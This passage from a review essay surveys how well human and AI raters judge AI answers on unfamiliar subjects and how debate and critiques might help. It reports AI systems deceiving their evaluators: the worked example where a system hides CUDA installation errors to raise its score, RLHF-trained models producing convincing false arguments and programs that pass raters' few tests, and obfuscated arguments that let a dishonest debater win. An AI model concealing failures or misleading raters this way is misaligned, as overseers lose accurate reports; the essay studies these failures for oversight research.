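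The main result follows from a simple identity. On average, a behaviour's apparent value equals its true value, plus the amount by which the rater overestimates it, minus the amount by which she underestimates it. Suppose training favours behaviour A when B is better. A must look better than B while being worth less, so the rater must overestimate A more than B, or underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because the system gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF picks a behaviour that is not the best and the best one would not have won the rater's highest score. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, but not that the system intends to mislead anyone.

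In one example, a system installs drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for general computing. The system can hide a failed installation by adding a short instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of the log. In one set of values tested, the drivers add 1 point and a working CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The installation works half the time.

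If CUDA fails and the system has hidden the errors, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the system had stopped after the drivers. The rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, so she scores the log at −2, the average of −5 and 1. She scores a visible failure at −4. Hiding the errors therefore gains the system two points every time the CUDA installation fails.

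| What the system does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF would teach this system to hide its errors. To prevent that, the rater would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that a short log concealed a failure. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding, so a rater who penalizes hiding more doesn't need to be as sure.

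However, suspicion can also lead to overjustification. Suppose installing CUDA works only one time in ten, so it is best to stop after installing the drivers. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that a short log conceals a failure values that log at −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA averages −2.5, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail over an honest decision to stop.

The rater in this example knows exactly what a failed installation is worth but cannot see whether one happened. A rater who saw the whole log but did not recognise the error message would be no better able to tell the two cases apart. Lang and colleagues remark that evaluators who do not fully understand what they see may not notice when an AI system is lying. So the result probably applies to missing domain knowledge too, although the model leaves out that a novice may also be wrong about what each outcome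 is worth.

Lang and colleagues tested the idealised model only on small examples with simulated raters. They say its assumptions about how people form and use beliefs are unrealistic, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

Lang and colleagues also tried supplying the learning algorithm with what the rater believed when she saw each log. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, the adjusted version chose the best one in three, once by luck. It failed in the case shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so no number of the rater's scores can reveal which of the two she would prefer. One remedy they suggest is to combine cheap ratings of this kind with some expensive ones from people who have seen everything the system did.

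## What happens when people rate AI answers on subjects they do not know?

Suppose an AI system advises Mr Lee to take an anticoagulant, although he has just had a bleed in his brain. A rater could miss this mistake for three reasons. A cardiologist with thirty seconds to rate the answer may lack the time to find it. A cardiologist who hasn't been told about the bleed lacks the evidence. Mr Lee's daughter could have his full medical record and a free weekend and still miss it, because she lacks the medical knowledge.

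A developer can pay raters to spend more time or show them more of what happened, but the daughter's problem is harder to fix. It is an expertise mismatch, a gap between the knowledge a question requires and the knowledge its judge has. Studies of how people rate AI answers often mix these problems up, and the best-known study has little to do with missing knowledge.

### Who the raters are

Developers and researchers hire generalist freelancers through sites such as Upwork. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people this way, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

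On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit a question, read answers from two models and pick the better one. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use such ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although the ratings often come from untrained, anonymous people who spend as little as a minute on each. Users also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the reply.

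Specialists cost more to hire as raters than non-specialists. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and then grade AI systems' answers. For *CLExEval* (2026), Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues collected 5,600 scores from physicians on how AI systems reasoned about rare diseases.

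The rater is increasingly another AI model. Krumdick and colleagues attribute this to models' low cost, ease of use at scale and close agreement with people's preferences about style. Companies publish little about how much each kind of rater contributes to training a particular system, so it is hard to say how often a rater knows the subject.

### Questions that people couldn't look up

The clearest evidence on missing knowledge comes from people answering questions themselves rather than rating answers. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions that experts with PhDs wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. Skilled people from other fields spent an average of over 30 minutes on each question, with unrestricted web access. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives their score as 34 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for experts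 in the subject.

Guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The non-experts' 34 per cent is what someone would get by knowing 12 per cent of the answers and guessing the rest. For the experts, the equivalent figure is 53 per cent. The non-experts had plenty of time and nearly all the evidence they could want, so their low score mostly reflects missing knowledge. But the questions were chosen to be hard to answer with a search engine, and many things people ask AI systems are easier to look up.

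Answering a question is also different from judging an argument for an answer. Judging may be easier, because a good argument can supply the step that the reader was missing, as it did for many people who read the solution to the puzzle about Linda. It may also be harder, because an argument can persuade the reader of a wrong answer, and a list of four options contains no arguments. GPQA can't show which effect is larger.

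Models have since overtaken the experts. OpenAI puts the expert score at 70 per cent and reports that GPT-4 scored 39 per cent in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent two years later. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 per cent on the 198 hardest questions. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because scores have little room left to rise.

A person who rates AI answers on a subject she does not know will usually know less than the system, which makes her rejections less reliable as evidence that an answer is wrong. For example, a hypothetical novice accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments and 70 per cent of unsound ones. If she rates 100 answers, of which 96 are right, she will reject about ten right answers and only about one wrong one. A developer who trained the system to avoid the answers she rejected would mostly be training it to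 avoid right answers.

### Medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared lay and expert judgments of the same answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the researchers classed 56 per cent of the answers as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low.

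The researchers then showed 96 members of the public ten questions each. Each question came with an answer from either GPT-3 or a HealthTap doctor, and the participants were not told which.

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthy (out of 5) | Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
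| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Accurate answers had a truth advantage of only 0.08 over inaccurate ones, compared with 0.39 when the psychology students judged arguments about smoking. An answer picked at random from the 150 had a 56 per cent chance of being highly accurate. If a member of the public had called it valid, that chance rose to about 58 per cent.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix her subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that it might, but that this wasn't guaranteed. A doctor said no, because the trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. A lay reader has no reason to find GPT-3's reply odd, and it sounds suitably cautious.

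The physicians read the same questions and answers as the public and had no extra evidence about the patients, but they did have medical knowledge. That knowledge may not explain the whole difference in ratings, because the physicians who set the standard apparently also knew that they were grading an AI system, which seems to have made them stricter. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to grade answers without knowing the source, these physicians scored GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors about equally. Physicians who knew the source scored GPT-3 significantly lower.

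The low-accuracy group was also broad, since three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in it. Some of the answers the public wrongly approved may have had little wrong with them. If so, the true advantage was somewhat larger than 0.08.

The doctors probably scored low because of how they wrote. Many of their replies were hurried and full of typos, and people found them harder to understand than GPT-3's (3.97 out of 5 for the doctors, about 4.5 for GPT-3). As in the experiments on simple science writing, people seem to have preferred the answer that was easier to read.

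Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several AI systems over three rounds of tasks from different disciplines. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written but mistaken answers. They also tended to merge separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, into one general impression. It isn't clear whether a lack of knowledge caused these problems, because denser tasks also demand more time and the researchers changed the rating forms between rounds.

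### Three minutes for a long story

Wen and colleagues asked whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. Their main task used stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), each with a question and two possible answers. A small language model chose an answer and argued for it. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Raters could see the story on the screen and earned a bonus for choosing correctly.

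Raters judged the model's output on 250 questions before and after RLHF. In one version, a reward model trained on earlier human judgments of similar arguments predicted which arguments people would accept, and the training rewarded those. In another, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In a third experiment, on programming, Wen and colleagues gave ten students of computer science or electronic engineering ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The training for this experiment rewarded programs that passed two simple tests.

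| Task | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | All judgments wrong before | All judgments wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier human judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved their output more often. In the first row, raters' performance fell from slightly better than a coin toss to worse than one.

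Raters' comments suggest why. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end, which anyone could notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read and passed the few tests raters typically wrote. One program passed every test the raters tried but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the first test a rater wrote. This is what one would expect if selection removes visible faults and leaves hidden ones.

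These raters mostly lacked time, rather than domain knowledge in the usual sense. The stories were in their own language and contained the answer, but reading one in three minutes would mean reading about five times as fast as most adults do. The raters used up their time both before and after training. The experiment therefore can't show how they would have judged answers about tax law or chemistry, or whether someone with an hour to read would have been fooled.

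### What was wrong with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report a more serious problem with the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They set out to build on the study and found what they regard as major bugs in its code.

The first concerns the model that wrote the arguments. During training, the code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens, around a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, it found that 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. With so little of each story, the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly. In their reruns of the original code, it chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

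The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the story. Their scores could therefore reflect only how convincing an argument sounded, not whether it was true.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, with full stories for both models. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original study it stayed around 50. The model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate.

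The missing text may not have caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't trade accuracy for reward. Changing the model, or letting it reason first, may also have mattered. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the version in which false positives rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, though that version's reward model had also never seen the stories. For programming, they found that the code had cut short about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions. This might have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to follow, but they didn't test whether it did.

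Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters often can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but the original paper did not mention these limits and presented its training as standard practice.

The criticism does not undermine the human ratings. People given three minutes approved more wrong answers from the trained models, and nobody has found a fault in how Wen and colleagues counted them. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect is usually so large. It is better read as an accidental experiment on missing evidence. Neither the model nor the judge it learned from could see which answer was right, and the resulting arguments also persuaded people who had no time to check. This is close to the situation that Lang and colleagues analysed, in which the rater sees only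 part of what happened.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in released products trained on user feedback. But they question how strong the incentive is when developers train on the judgments of paid raters who can see the relevant material.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

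AI systems usually explain their answers, and a good explanation should make up for some of the knowledge a rater lacks. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether explanations do this. An explanation has what the paper calls "error verifiability" if it helps a reader tell whether the answer is right.

Zhu and colleagues sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater who sees only the answer judges it correctly. They then show a rater the explanation as well, work out the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the four shares. A rater who approves everything scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the other two, for an average of 0.5. Simply counting correct verdicts would be misleading, because the same rater would score 90 per cent if the system were right 90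 per cent of the time.

The table shows results for two models on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. The small OLMo2-7B got 56 per cent of the questions right, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 got 83 per cent.

| The answer is | From the answer alone, the rater | The explanation should | Correct verdicts, OLMo2-7B | Correct verdicts, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Not put her off | 0.89 | 1.00 |
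| Right | Rejects it | Change her mind | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Not win her over | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Reveal the mistake | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Average | | | 0.65 | 0.56 |

People found DeepSeek-V3's explanations persuasive whether or not its answers were right. When a wrong answer looked right on its own, the explanation helped people spot the mistake only 5 per cent of the time. When the answer looked wrong on its own, people still approved it 72 per cent of the time after reading the explanation.

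All the raters behind these figures were small models. Their task was also slightly unfair, because they could reason briefly before judging an answer by itself but had to give an immediate verdict when they saw the explanation. Zhu and colleagues chose this setup because it best matched how people had judged a set of mathematics problems, but some of the approvals in the third row may have come from the raters having no chance to reason rather than from the explanation.

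Zhu and colleagues report that stronger models tended to have less verifiable explanations on all five of their tests. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which scored higher on verifiability than all three small models on a set of competition mathematics problems. Strong models also make few mistakes on easy tests, and those are likely to be on unusually difficult questions, where mistakes would be hard to catch however the model explained itself. This is less of a problem for the MMLU results, because DeepSeek-V3 got about one in six of those questions wrong.

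The human study was much smaller, with nineteen undergraduates. Each judged eight answers to competition problems without explanations and eight with them, and half of the answers were wrong. They had about three minutes for each answer and could not use calculators, scratch paper or the web. They judged 127 of 152 answers correctly without explanations (83.6 per cent) and 123 of 152 with them (80.9 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations did not visibly help, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they did harm.

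These students were not novices either, since to qualify they had to pass a test that included finding mistakes in a model's solutions. Many could presumably solve the problems themselves. The small models were less able when they had to judge a bare answer immediately, but explanations raised their accuracy on the same problems from 55 to 85 per cent. In mathematics, then, an explanation may be most useful to a judge who hasn't worked the problem out, because she can check the steps on the page.

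Zhu and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by rewriting them in numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language. None of these changes consistently helped raters, and on grade-school arithmetic problems all three made errors harder to catch. For mathematics, raters did better when a model compared the answer with its other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This did not reliably work for factual questions, where raters improved only when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones. With these notes, the average score for one small model on MMLU rose from 0.63 to 0.71.

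A reader who doesn't know whether anticoagulants restore a normal heartbeat is in the same position. A note beside the false premise would help her, but numbering the steps of the argument would not.

### Model judges that do not know the answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether models, which now do much of the rating, have the same weakness. They used their finance questions and 40 corrected questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing test. Six models answered every question, experts marked each answer right or wrong, and five of the models then acted as judges.

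The researchers measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The table separates questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer | Questions it could not answer, with an expert's answer to compare |
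|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without help, the judges were not much better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. They did far better on the same questions when they had an expert's answer (last column), which is evidence against the idea that those questions were just harder to grade.

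A wrong reference answer was worse than none. When GPT-4o compared a right and a wrong answer to questions it could not answer correctly itself, its agreement with the experts was 0.30 without a reference. Agreement fell to 0.16 when it used its own mistaken answer as the reference. Like the hearer who is sure that nobody qualifies as a doctor before 35, it was judging correct answers against a false one.

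Such mistakes can get into the tests that developers rely on. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to those 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned.

All of these judges are now old, and current models could answer many more of the questions. But the problem remains for questions at the edge of what models can do. Developers most need reliable grades on those questions, and a model judge is most likely to get them wrong itself.

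People without domain knowledge also benefit from having a reference answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors graded AI answers to legal questions using the official answers and relevant documents. They considered legal training unnecessary for this task, and their grades agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Agreement does not prove that the grades were correct, but the graders in effect had to judge only whether two texts said the same thing, which is easier than working out the law.

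Replacing physicians with AI judges doesn't always work. Ajmal M. and colleagues took 142 AI responses to difficult medical cases that physicians had given very low scores, and asked four small or older models to grade them. Each model received the full case, the marking scheme and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini still passed 48 per cent of the responses, and Llama 3.1 8B passed 89 per cent. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model with special medical training, passed every response for which it gave a valid score.

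In one case, an AI system's reasoning pointed to pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of a baby's stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further down. Physicians marked the diagnosis wrong, but the automated judges, which had the correct diagnosis for comparison, gave it full marks.

These figures overstate the problem in some respects. The physicians' low scores covered seven qualities, including how well a response weighed alternative diagnoses, and knowing the right diagnosis helps less in judging those. The test also included no good responses, so it can't show whether a lenient judge would have scored good ones higher. But the judges who missed the duodenal atresia had both the correct answer and the whole response. They apparently gave credit for reasoning that sounded right and failed to compare the two diagnoses.

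In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI systems took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Another model graded their answers, and its grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee, whose members were experienced in the field. The committee found serious errors of legal reasoning in the answers and said one "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

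## Can debate, critiques or expert-written criteria replace the missing knowledge?

A person who misses a fault may still recognise it once someone points it out. The student KC found the mistake in line 2 of a proof when her interviewer asked where the m had come from. Several methods for supervising AI systems rely on this ability. A critic that knows more than the judge, often another AI system, looks for faults, and the judge only has to decide whether they are real. How well this works depends on how much the judge needs to know to make that decision.

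### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge:

1. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them told her the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

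In a debate, a system can win by showing the judge faults in its opponent's case, so each system has a reason to look for faults and to avoid claims the other could expose. In the original proposal, the systems choose their own answers and may agree. Many experiments instead assign one system the right answer and the other a wrong one.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of dispute, which two capable opponents chose because they thought it decisive. She doesn't have to think of passports herself or weigh everything that might matter about the two places.

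In principle, debate can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says how many prime numbers are below some huge number. To defend her total, she must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. For numbers up to a million, about 20 splits leave a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that one number is prime.

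The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. A refutation works only if the judge accepts it, and they worry that if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind.

### Disputes in unfamiliar words

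Irving and colleagues also consider a judge who doesn't know the subject. Two systems are debating a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is on page 1,729, and Bob says that there is no mistake there. They narrow the dispute down to four statements:

1. Every free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
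2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

If Alice accepts the first three statements and disputes the fourth, the judge can see that Alice is wrong without knowing what a functor is. The judge only needs to follow a simple inference, which a careful novice can do on any subject.

But this works only because the debaters agree about the premises. If Alice had disputed the third statement, the judge couldn't have told who was right, and the debate would have had to continue. The doctors advising Mr Lee's daughter disagree about a premise when one says that anticoagulants restore a normal heartbeat and the other says that they don't. To settle this, they would have to reach something she can check, such as a sentence in the drug's official information. She would need to understand the sentence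 and know that the document is reliable, but she wouldn't need to know any cardiology.

Some disputes may never reach such a point. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments can depend on concepts the judge can't understand. An argument may also rely on a method of weighing evidence that she doesn't know. A debater would then first have to convince her that the method is sound.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

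In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, dishonest debaters found many ways to win. Some, for example, made an ambiguous statement and later claimed it had meant whatever suited them. The researchers changed the rules to stop such tactics. The rules meant for AI systems let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what was said later.

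They found no rule that dealt with what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion with a mistake somewhere that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that one of the steps must be wrong. The judge sees a long argument in which almost every step she checks is fine. She would see much the same thing if the argument were sound and a dishonest opponent insisted it had a mistake somewhere.

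Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but standard tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater could choose some number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent couldn't say which without learning something about where the factors are. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool anyone, because a debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They had more trouble with their physics questions, because they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for all of them that looked like honest ones.

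In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then does the same with many others. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is only about one in a thousand. The debater can therefore be confident that at least one claim is false without knowing which.

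The judge could check steps at random, but this soon becomes impractical because if one step in a thousand is false, checking 20 of them will find it only 2 per cent of the time. Each extra check also makes her less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically. If she wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct steps, a sound argument of 100 steps will survive a full check only 13 per cent of the time. The paper also cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

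This is a particular problem when the judge lacks domain knowledge. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something even though they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Experts have concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. A cardiologist might need two sentences to convince a colleague about Mr Lee. To convince his daughter, the cardiologist would have to replace each technical idea with a chain of simpler ones, and a mistake is easier to hide in a long chain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that even when an AI system's own version of a computation is short, the version that a person could judge may be far too long to produce.

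In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new form of debate meant to reduce this risk. Its mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the debaters and the problem.

### Judges who lacked the text

The first clear experimental success came from debates about short stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended different answers to a difficult question about it. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters could show her short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

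For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had read the story and argued for the right answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84 per cent of debates and in 74 per cent of sessions with an adviser. The debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage.

The judges' mistakes suggest why a second debater helped. In 52 per cent of the mistakes made with a single human adviser, the adviser had withheld or obscured the relevant evidence. In 46 per cent of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or passage. Michael and colleagues therefore expect greater skill to make debate more reliable and a single adviser less reliable.

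These judges lacked evidence rather than domain knowledge. The stories were in ordinary English, so a judge could usually understand the decisive passage once someone showed it to her. Mr Lee's daughter, however, might read the decisive passage in his medical record without knowing it was decisive.

Two studies from 2024 fit this distinction. Khan and colleagues also hid a text from the judges and found that debates between strong models helped both people and weaker models answer questions about it. Kenton and colleagues included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On these tasks, debate was not consistently better than having a model judge answer directly, and it could make the judge less accurate when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

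### Judges who lacked the knowledge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing missing knowledge. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and artificial embryos. They collected 507 judgments from people who had agreed not to look anything up.

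The researchers first asked each person a general question about the subject, and kept a rough balance between people who got it right and people who got it wrong. Each person then chose which of two statements seemed true, so guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. Most went on to read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Others questioned a single copy, which defended either the true statement or the false one. Everyone then chose again.

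| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

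Carro and colleagues emphasise the second row, where accuracy rose by 16 points, but that probably overstates the benefit. This group happened to start well below 50 per cent, so some improvement was likely even if people had only guessed again. Their final score of 53 out of 92 is also not reliably better than chance. The last two groups read the same kind of debate before they discussed anything, so their results up to that point are a further test. Across the three debate groups, 157 of 324 people (48 per cent) were right before the debate and 190 (59 per cent) afterwards. The final accuracy is clearly better than chance, but about two people in five still had the wrong answer.

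The single adviser made people more confident but didn't improve their accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for the 92 people who read a debate.

False background beliefs were hard to overcome. In the same group of 92, people who had got the general question wrong improved from 20 to 44 per cent correct on the specific one, so most still chose the false statement. Those who had got the general question right improved from 62 to 70 per cent.

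In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government paid for research into such flights and then decided that they weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other debater denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The inference is reasonable, but the premise is false. A judge who has heard of Concorde can reject the premise, even if she hadn't thought of Concorde when she first answered, while a judge who hasn't has only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

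So some of the improvement may have come from debates reminding people of things they already knew, much as a hint helps someone who has missed the error about Moses, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. The questions were about simple facts, and no specialist had checked the statements. Judging a long argument in an unfamiliar field would probably be harder.

Majority voting helped about as much as it usually does. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 63 per cent afterwards. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it.

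Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The larger models had little room to improve, because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to give up a belief.

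### When the wrong side argues better

An honest debater may expose a fault and still lose, because the judge doesn't recognise the fault or finds the other side more impressive. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much presentation matters. Each of 369 people read a debate between models about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. The participants had not read the story, and the debaters were told to stick to its facts.

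In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to a point from its opening. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The four techniques had similar effects, though the study was too small to establish the effect of any single one. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary padding or jargon might have less effect.

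People chose the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and the order was fixed for each. Overall, people were right only about half the time. The researchers had made the task difficult by pairing the culprit with the innocent character whom readers of the story most often accused. They didn't test people without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debate helped.

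People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. That might work for detective stories, where readers know roughly what counts as a clue. A novice reading about a drug trial would first have to learn which details matter.

### One critique instead of a debate

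A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another say whether it agreed with the solution and why. The two could then reply to each other. A weaker model saw the problem and the solution and judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version in which only the first model spoke.

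Adding a critic raised the judge's score in three of the five combinations of models tested, by between 7 and 16 points on a 0-to-100 scale that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and the replies that followed had no measurable effect.

The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one unsuccessful combination, the judge did its own checking in at least 67 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31 per cent with one. The judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues had only five combinations, so they can't rule out that the successful judges were simply more capable models.

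Critiques of programs are often easy to test, because the critic can name an input on which the program fails and the judge can work through it. Likewise, a critic of the flawed proof about primes only has to tell the judge to try the number 9. But if a critic tells Mr Lee's daughter that anticoagulants don't affect the rhythm of the heart, she has no such example to work through. She can only use source vigilance again and decide whether to trust the critic.

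### Faults that aren't there

Trusting critiques written by models is risky. Elasky and colleagues cite studies by Saunders and others (2022) and McAleese and others (2024), in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code but also reported problems that didn't exist.

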